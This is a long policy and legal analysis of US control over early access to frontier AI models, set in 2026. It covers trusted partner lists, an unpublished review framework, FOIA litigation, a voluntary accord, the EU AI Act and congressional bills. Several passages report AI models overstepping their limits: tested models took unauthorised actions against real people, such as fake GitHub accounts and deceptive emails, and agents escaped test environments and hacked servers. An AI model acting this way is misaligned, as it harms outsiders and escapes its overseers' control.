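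Google announced its flagship model on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). "Trusted cyber defenders" got it first, and paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next, according to Kanchwala, in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October, according to a second post by Kavukcuoglu (2026). The word "trusted" does not show that officials influenced Google's choice. It recalls the executive order, but OpenAI had used it for its own programme since February.

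| Model | First users | Who ran the list | Lead over other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers | OpenAI, with officials approving names | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some Daybreak organisations and Microsoft customers | OpenAI and Microsoft | From one day |
| Astra's advanced cyber abilities | A small group of testers | OpenAI | Weeks, by OpenAI's plan |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Cyber defenders | Google | Up to 13 days |

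These releases count against the strongest reading of CNBC's report. CNBC thought the future of Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt, yet by September Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Officials could hardly have vetted each of these individually, but they could easily have vetted the small group that tested Astra's advanced abilities. OpenAI published nothing that rules this out.

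### Trusted partner status

The administration set up its own "trusted partner" programme, which gives members the most advanced models before the public. In September The Information reported that companies were eager to join but did not know how membership worked. A month earlier, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported that it was unclear who would qualify, and whether any foreign government could. This mattered to the allied governments that had lost access to Fable in June.

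Membership matters more than approval for a single model. A company that missed the GPT-5.6 preview was two weeks behind but might be included in the next one. If trusted partners get each new covered model early, a company outside the programme falls behind with every release. The executive order does not mention membership. It has the developer and the government choose partners together, and they could make a new choice for each model.

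The programme can exist alongside the companies' own lists. The September evidence most likely means that officials have most influence over who sees a covered model before its launch, while developers still decide who gets access first on launch day. That would fit both The Information's report and the release of Astra. OpenAI could settle this by publishing which organisations used Astra in August and who proposed each one.

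### Who gains from early access

Some Daybreak organisations got Astra one day early, which is worth very little, but access to the restricted cyber abilities is worth much more. OpenAI tested how well models could turn software flaws from the previous three months into working attacks, and Astra scored 39%, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A security company that has those abilities for six weeks can find dangerous flaws that its competitors miss, and customers who switch to it may never switch back.

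Early access can also help companies outside computer security. Harvey could adapt its product to Astra before the launch, while a smaller legal software company without early access had to start afterwards. Developers have always favoured some customers, and this is usually a matter between the two companies. It becomes a public matter when officials help choose who gets access, because the government is giving one competitor an advantage over another.

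Large companies would probably do well even if officials tried hard to be fair. They have staff in Washington, employees with security clearances and years of dealings with the agencies involved. They also know more about the rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the government's review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the framework secret favours established companies. Stan's argument is about the review of models, but it also applies to the choice of partners. Microsoft, Google and Nvidia know the rules for reviewing models and, as launch partners in Glasswing, also compete for early access to other developers' models.

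Like the hypothetical Northlake, a developer will probably give up a small customer rather than argue with officials. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advised that taking part in the government's scheme may bring a developer credibility and "access to trusted deployment channels".

Outsiders can't judge whether officials have favoured political friends without knowing whom they accepted and rejected. A precedent from Trump's first term gives reason to check. The government exempted some importers from its tariffs on Chinese goods, and the economists Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas later found that companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to get an exemption, while those that had donated to Democrats were less likely. They could test this because the government had published the applications and its decisions. Publishing the trusted partner decisions, even after a year's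 delay, would let researchers run the same test.

### Reasons for a short or secret list

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview in April, and unauthorised access could do more damage now. When experts tested Astra without its usual safeguards, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. Officials therefore have good reason to give access first to a few organisations that guard their accounts well.

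Keeping the partners' names secret has a similar purpose. An attacker with the full list could look for its weakest member. The list might also reveal which systems the government considers most vulnerable. And if officials published exactly how they detect front companies, a foreign intelligence service could design one that evades detection.

These are good reasons to hide the details of security checks, and perhaps a few names, but much weaker reasons to hide the general criteria. An attacker learns nothing from a rule that favours companies whose software runs in hospitals, and a front company would struggle to fake ten years of hospital contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the names of some partners, and Jane Street and Harvey let OpenAI quote them on Astra's launch page. Those companies evidently thought the publicity was worth the risk.

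The technical lead that justifies a short list kept shrinking over the summer. CNBC noted in its July report that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had that day unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," wrote David Sacks, who thought America was restricting itself with rules that other countries would ignore. Sacks had a point about models at that level, since a list cannot keep their abilities from attackers who can get them elsewhere. But the models Kimi K3 caught up with were already on general sale in America. A short list still makes sense for a model while it is well ahead of the rest.

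### A hospital-software firm applies

Suppose the invented Ohio company that missed the GPT-5.6 preview tries again in November. It has 60 employees, and 140 small hospitals use its software to order medicines. It wants to become a trusted partner so that it can check its code with the next covered model before attackers have a comparable one.

**Where to apply.** The executive order does not name an office that takes applications. CISA is a sensible choice because its job under the order includes helping rural hospitals get security tools. The company supplies rural hospitals but does not run one, so it should ask a few of its customers to write as well. It could also report flaws to Gold Eagle, but the White House has not promised participants model access in return.

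Without a published definition of a trusted partner, the company can only guess what officials want. It might stress the number of patients who depend on its software. It might also stress its American ownership and strong security, since officials have shown concern about foreign links and stolen accounts.

The order sets no deadline for choosing partners. If CISA takes a month to answer and the early-access period lasts 13 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, a company that applies during that period will get its answer after the model has gone on sale. Companies would do better to apply before the next model is announced and ask to be considered for later ones too.

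A company that wants reasons for a refusal should apply in writing, because the Administrative Procedure Act's duty to explain a refusal covers only written requests made in connection with an agency proceeding. CISA might reply that there is no proceeding, because the scheme is voluntary and developers choose their own customers, and a judge might agree.

Even a one-sentence explanation could help the company correct a mistake. For example, an official might have confused it with a similarly named company that has a Chinese investor. If the company knew, it could send its ownership records and clear up the mistake in a day. Otherwise, it may lose access to every later model. In June, SK Telecom was able to deny its supposed links to China only because reporters had named it.

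The order provides no way to appeal. The company can ask the same officials to reconsider, or ask its member of Congress to make enquiries. An agency will often answer an enquiry from Congress when it would not answer a small company's letter, but it does not have to change its decision.

The company would learn more by applying to OpenAI, which invites critical infrastructure operators and "supporting organizations" to apply through Daybreak's website. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for defenders who have little money, and mentioned health systems among those it wants to help. If OpenAI turns the company down, it can try another developer or buy one of more than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners that include the Daybreak models.

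The company should therefore start with Daybreak. Trusted partner status would mainly give it two extra weeks before a launch, which is probably not worth hiring a lobbyist for. That would change if the most useful abilities were limited to trusted partners for months, because the company's larger competitors could then offer hospitals safer software than it could.

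## The unpublished review framework and the September accord

The hospital-software company in Ohio could have written a better application if it had been able to read the government's rules. Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and on 3 August a White House official said they had finished on time. The official would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

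### Who has seen it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with a larger group. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies also came. A month later Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, wrote that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations, so few of them probably attended. Some of the companies invited may not have learned much either. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

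The White House had still not published the text by 10 September, when CBS News reported on it, or by 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open. On 30 October the government refused in writing to release any of it, and there is no sign that it has reversed that decision.

### The reported terms

Several people briefed on the August meeting told Axios that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. They said neither of the last two conditions is clearly defined. Officials may be relying on the classified threshold to define them, but that does not help a developer who cannot see it. A model can also stop being state of the art within weeks if a competitor launches a better one.

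The first condition exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy. According to Axios, officials also stated in the framework that it does not restrict open models after release.

The exemption is odd from a security point of view because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a hosted one. The practical argument for it is that many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American review would not cover them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't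 care about that".

American developers of open models avoid a month of testing, which helps them catch up with the leaders. But some told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models with what looks like government approval. They were also unsure whether they could submit an open model if they wanted to.

Axios also reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch to the 30-day review. The models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing" them. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. That would be a heavy burden on developers, because engineers are usually still fixing a model in the month before launch. It would also address a real danger, as models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for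 sharing AI models, in July. But the restriction might instead apply to government employees, since the framework was meant to set rules against insider risk while the government has access.

Various officials will conduct the review, with no single office in charge. A developer like the hypothetical Northlake still would not know from public sources where to send its first question.

### Sharing models with foreign governments

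In Lawfare, Conner asks, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The press reports partly answer the first two questions but not the third, in which allied governments had a strong interest after losing access to Fable and Mythos in June.

Britain has the most at stake because its AI Security Institute tests American models. In July, the institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for security tests, and the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Nolan. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. American officials and developers would presumably want to know about such behaviour before a launch.

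Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing to obtain the framework, reads the executive order as giving the US government exclusive access for up to 30 days. If the framework follows that reading, British testers would have to wait until the American review ended. They might then get the model as trusted partners, or only when the public does. A developer that already shares models with the institute would also need to know whether continuing would break its understanding with Washington.

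An exclusive period limits the number of places from which someone could steal the model, and officials may want time to fix a dangerous flaw before telling other governments about it. Neither reason requires officials to keep the rule itself secret from allies.

### The coalition's letter

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. The signatories, who disagree about much else, include Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and, on the right, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation.

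In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted online, they asked for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They accepted that officials might have legitimate confidentiality or national security reasons to withhold some parts. They also wanted Congress to have full access while it works on its own rules for frontier AI.

The letter's economic argument is that a framework shared only with the largest companies could distort the market, help those companies shape the rules in their own favour, and entrench their models. This is most convincing for a small company building a closed model close to the frontier. OpenAI can plan its tests, staffing and launch date around the review, whereas the small company might learn of a requirement a month before launch, and its investors would struggle to judge how much delay to expect. The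 argument is weaker for developers of open models, because the framework reportedly does not apply to them, and for companies whose models are far below the threshold.

The White House does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. In August, an official had told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified.

### The information request and the senators' letter

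Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued in the federal trial court in Washington, naming as defendants two White House offices (ONCD and OSTP), the Treasury, and BIS, the export control bureau. Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion had sued over the June order, filed a declaration supporting the request for a quick ruling, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

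In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy said it wanted the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It argued that the information would soon be out of date because developers release new models every few weeks or months.

On 30 October the ONCD answered for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. However, agencies in such a case have to list the records they withhold and give a reason for each. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which shows three kinds of record:

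- A seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which includes discussion of legal authority between the ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- 28 emails and letters to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, which identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

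Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle, and the government pointed only to the May draft. That draft predates the signed order, and it predates the finished framework by more than two months. Officials may have discussed legal authority in records that the four agencies did not find or that other agencies hold. Still, if someone had written a legal opinion on the finished framework, one of these four agencies would be a likely place to find it.

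The government took 84 days to reply, well beyond the Act's usual 20 working days, but such delays are common. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* notes that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even simple requests. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

Shortly before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking what standards it used to evaluate models and what basis it had for the export restrictions on Anthropic. The senators wanted clear public rules in place of the White House's shifting instructions, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. No public reply is known. The senators belong to the minority party, so they cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena without Republican help.

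### What could lawfully stay secret

The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release a record unless one of nine exemptions applies. Even then, agencies must release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government relies on four exemptions: classified information (Exemption 1), information that another statute protects (Exemption 3), confidential business information (Exemption 4), and privileged internal communications (Exemption 5). These exemptions lead to different results for the benchmark, the framework, the emails and the legal advice.

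#### The benchmark and threshold

The government can almost certainly keep these secret. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify information on certain subjects, including technology related to national security, if they can identify the damage that disclosure might cause. A published test would help attackers learn which abilities the government fears most and let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

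#### The framework

The government's case for withholding all seven pages is much weaker. The government invokes Exemption 1, although the executive order does not classify the framework and the official implied in August that it was unclassified. There are two likely explanations. The official may have been speaking imprecisely about a document that was already classified, but then officials could lawfully show it only to company employees with security clearances. Or someone may have classified it later. That is allowed even after a request arrives, but only if a senior official personally directs it, document by document.

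The classification order also bars officials from classifying information to "restrain competition" or avoid embarrassment. Protect Democracy would struggle to prove such a motive, but the coalition's complaint about large companies would be legally stronger if internal emails showed that officials wanted to protect those companies from competitors.

Exemption 3 looks doubtful too. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects technical details of threats and defences that companies share with the government. But officials wrote the framework, and its rules on who may use a model and for how long are not technical details of a threat.

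Exemption 5 protects advice that officials give before a decision, so that they can speak frankly. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975), the Supreme Court held that it does not protect the rules an agency finally adopts. The exemption also covers only communications within the government. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Court refused to apply it to documents exchanged between the Interior Department and Indian tribes, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own interests in how the government reviews their models, so a framework that officials gave them to read is hard to call internal.

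The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications. In a separate case about military strikes on boats, a federal judge in New York held in October that officials can lose this privilege by circulating a document too widely, even inside the executive branch. In *Opinion & Order*, the judge (Engelmayer, 2026) called the government's argument that this was impossible "baseless". His decision does not bind the court in Washington, but a document shown to several competing companies has been shared more widely than one kept inside the government.

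Protect Democracy could still lose, because judges rarely second-guess officials who swear that disclosure would harm national security. But the judge can read the seven pages in private and order a partial release. The parts most likely to be released are the steps of the review, the deadlines, the offices involved, and any right to object. Officials could black out a passage about the benchmark or about how they store a model.

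#### The names of trusted partners

The government's argument for Exemption 4 is strongest for the partners' names, because they came from customer lists that developers supplied in confidence. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers business information that the owner keeps private and gives to the government under a promise of secrecy. The argument doesn't apply to a partner that has already announced its early access, since its name is no longer private.

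Officials could black out the customers' names and still release the details of the government's decisions: the date of each email, the developer and model concerned, the number of partners cleared, and any general reasons. That would protect the customers while showing how often officials turned companies down.

#### The legal advice

The government can probably withhold lawyers' advice on the May draft, because the privilege protects what lawyers told officials in confidence. The White House can still name the statute it relies on in one sentence. Most of the exemptions permit secrecy without requiring it, and the President can declassify the framework at any time. The coalition was therefore right to write to him, whatever happens in court.

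### The argument that this is licensing

Conner made the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, where he runs technology policy. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. He sees the June order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer with a new model, starting with OpenAI and GPT-5.6 two weeks later. He argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing agency does.

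Conner worries mainly about abuse. Under secret rules, he writes, officials could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democrats, or hold back a developer that competes with a company the President's family had invested in. He doesn't claim that either has happened. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to give the President a temporary power to restrict models.

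On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 26 June, the day OpenAI opened its preview. The post called the executive order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Under ordinary licensing, applicants at least know what they have to do. The framework may have partly answered this criticism, since a few companies now have seven pages of rules. But if Axios' sources are right that its main terms are undefined, even those companies still have to guess what the rules require.

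The administration replies that participation is voluntary, and the law mostly supports this. Section 3(c) of the executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and since 30 June no developer is known to have needed permission to launch a model. But the reply is less convincing as a description of how companies behave. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

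### Evidence that would separate the two descriptions

The clearest evidence of whether the scheme is voluntary would be a developer's refusal to take part. If a developer launched a covered model without offering it for review, and the government neither sent an export control letter nor cancelled a contract, the scheme would look voluntary. If officials punished the developer, Conner's description would be right. No such refusal is publicly known. OpenAI and Anthropic's cautious answer to the NSA about cryptography in December is not one, because it concerned research rather than a launch.

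The 28 emails and letters would be almost as useful. They worked as permits if developers always waited for one before giving a partner access, but were closer to a courtesy if developers often gave access first and informed officials afterwards. Comparing them with the lists that developers submitted would also show whether officials removed anyone, and whether a developer ever overruled them.

Even Bot Mutiny's short description of these records supports the critics. On 8 July a White House official said that no permission was "required or granted", but by then officials had apparently begun writing to developers about which partners they had cleared. Some of the June messages may concern Mythos 5, which needed a licence until 30 June, and one of the 28 records is a letter from the Commerce Department. The licence would not explain messages from August or September, but the description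 doesn't give a date or model for each record. The last record is from 17 September, two weeks after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so officials were apparently still clearing partners then.

The framework's wording would also matter, because it could determine whether a developer has to wait for a decision or can leave the review at any time, with a written promise that leaving will not affect its contracts or export treatment. Officials could help their own case by publishing such a promise.

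On present evidence, "de facto licensing" fairly describes how a developer chose its first customers for the strongest closed models between June and September. It is less clear that the term fits general release, because OpenAI and Google both put strong models on wide sale in the autumn and neither reported waiting for permission. The term does not fit open models at all.

### The accord of 29 September

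While the framework stayed secret, the White House made a public agreement with most of the same companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. Its four points focus on independent audits and "robust internal controls", which include monitoring what a company's models can do. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign.

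On 3 December the companies and the heads of the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines. They agreed that each company would hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies also committed to deadlines for setting up internal controls on model safety. The report lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth signatory.

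None of these reports mentions trusted partners, early customers or government approval of a launch, so the accord seems to leave the August framework unchanged. It may affect early access indirectly, because an auditor needs to use the model before the public does to catch problems before launch. The company hires the auditor itself, whereas officials help choose trusted partners. Officials might also rely on a good audit and ask for a shorter review, but they have not publicly promised to.

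Semafor calls the accord nonbinding, and "morally binding", the phrase in Duball's headline, means much the same in court. A company without an auditor on 1 January will not owe a fine for breaking the accord, and outsiders may not notice unless the company or the White House announces who the auditors are.

Other laws could still apply to a broken promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary privacy scheme for data from Europe. An AI company that advertised an outside audit it never had could face similar action. If it used that claim to sell shares, investors could also sue. These laws punish false statements, so a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably not be liable under either.

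Officials could respond to a company's broken commitment by buying from a competitor, leaving the company out of later meetings, or scrutinizing its next model more closely. They could do the same to a company that had kept every commitment, and nothing reported about the accord or the framework would give that company a way to object.

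## Powers over release written in statute: the EU AI Act and bills in Congress

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 statute, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover for defying it, whereas the September accord has no fines for companies that break their promises. Several members of Congress want to give the US government a similar power.

### How the European Commission can restrict a model

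Under the AI Act, a developer can launch a general-purpose model without anyone's approval. It must notify the Commission within two weeks if the model has "systemic risk", which roughly means it could do serious harm across the EU because of its capabilities. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

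Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical developer, sells its model in France, and the AI Office suspects that criminals are using it to attack hospitals. The office would normally start by asking Northlake for documents.

If the documents are not enough to show whether Northlake is obeying the Act, Article 92 lets the office test the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the demand, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing.

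Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask Northlake to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if the tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Act's condition for withdrawal is vaguer. Withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", although general EU law also requires it to be proportionate. Northlake can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

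The Act calls these measures requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northlake had a turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million.

#### Procedural rights and court review

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under the EU's product safety rules. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

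Northlake would have about two months to challenge a withdrawal in the EU's General Court. The judges could annul the decision if the Commission had exceeded its powers, broken an essential procedural rule or given inadequate reasons. They have more power over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase. But the withdrawal would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. EU judges rarely suspend a decision because of lost sales, since a company can seek compensation for them later.

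Northlake's customers would have much weaker rights. Under the test from the 1963 *Plaumann* case, someone to whom an EU decision is not addressed can challenge it only if it affects them directly and in a way that distinguishes them from everyone else. A French hospital that had used the model as hundreds of others had would almost certainly fail that test.

The Act does not mention a power to choose a model's customers. An official might argue that limiting a model to 20 named hospitals is one way to "restrict" it. But the Commission would have to explain in writing why those 20 were acceptable and others were not, and Northlake could ask a court to review the explanation.

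#### The reported investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The investigations would therefore concern safety during testing rather than early access to models.

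Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research and testing on a model that is not yet on the market. The Commission's best counterargument is Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The exemption is easier to defend when a test stays in the laboratory than when an agent breaks into someone else's server. The two provisions are in tension, and the EU courts have not yet had to reconcile them.

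### Three proposals in Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, Congress had three more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

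These proposals would apply to releases in the United States, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners' use of hosted models. None is law. This Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it hasn't passed by then.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had criticised the GPT-5.6 preview, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the bill to an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages that had drawn criticism for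 overriding state laws.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a developer was using only internally. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the detailed rules.

The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". This is presumably the test for an emergency order. A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping to make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, attacking computers without meaningful human oversight,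 or escaping its developer's control.

Under these definitions, Anthropic and the government could have argued over specific criteria in June. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have pointed to the eight other models that produced the same attack code as Fable. But the bill's separate exception for information that people can find elsewhere does not count other AI models as a source, so Commerce could have replied that Congress did not want one risky model to excuse another. Both sides would still have had to discuss whether the code could plausibly have contributed to a billion-dollar attack, which seems doubtful for an exploit of minor, known flaws.

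The bill's definition of "deploy" also affects staged release. Giving a model to an outside company mainly to evaluate or develop it does not count as deployment. Letting a security firm test Northlake's safeguards would therefore not count, but letting a bank use the model to scan its own software probably would.

The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules, with public comment. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework within a year. Private organisations licensed by the government would assess the largest developers.

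The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, which protects small developers from a regulator that wants more power. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, it is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

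#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas for regulation.

Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models, as under the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. The comparison fits the administration's influence over launches better than its choice of early customers, because a licence to release a model does not usually specify who may buy it.

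Under Executive Order 14409, Northlake can lawfully launch on day 66 if officials do not answer. The MONITOR Act would require a licence, so Northlake would have to wait for a reply. A deadline for the regulator therefore matters more in this bill than in the other two, but Hashim and colleagues do not mention one.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three that currently has sponsors from both parties. Maloy argued that developers should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

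The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the developer released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs described a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders.

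CAISI could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. The Fable affair took about three weeks, so 18 months is a long time to rely on emergency powers. A regulator would need time to write good testing standards, but Congress could start with the simplest duties, such as reporting dangerous incidents.

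### Reasons and appeals under the three proposals

Even if a bill has no provisions on giving reasons or hearing appeals, a developer would have rights under the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption for export controls would not cover a new power in a separate statute.

Northlake would therefore get a brief explanation if the regulator refused it a licence under the MONITOR Act, and it could ask a court to review the refusal. Agencies must also decide licence applications "within a reasonable time", and a court can order an agency to decide if it has delayed unreasonably. But courts often allow agencies months or years, so a fixed deadline in the bill would protect Northlake much better.

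A developer could also challenge an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act, since the order would bind it at once. Jacobs' office promises "due process" under the SAFE AI Act. The most useful form of due process would be a hearing within days of an emergency order, because even an unlawful order could ruin a launch long before a court's final judgment.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

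In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block deployment of dangerous models, with protection against favouritism. Anthropic had good reason to want both, because an official who can block one company's model and allow another's can reward friends and punish critics.

Anthropic turned its June proposals into a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

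Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically test developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Commerce would then have to ask a judge to block the release, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026).

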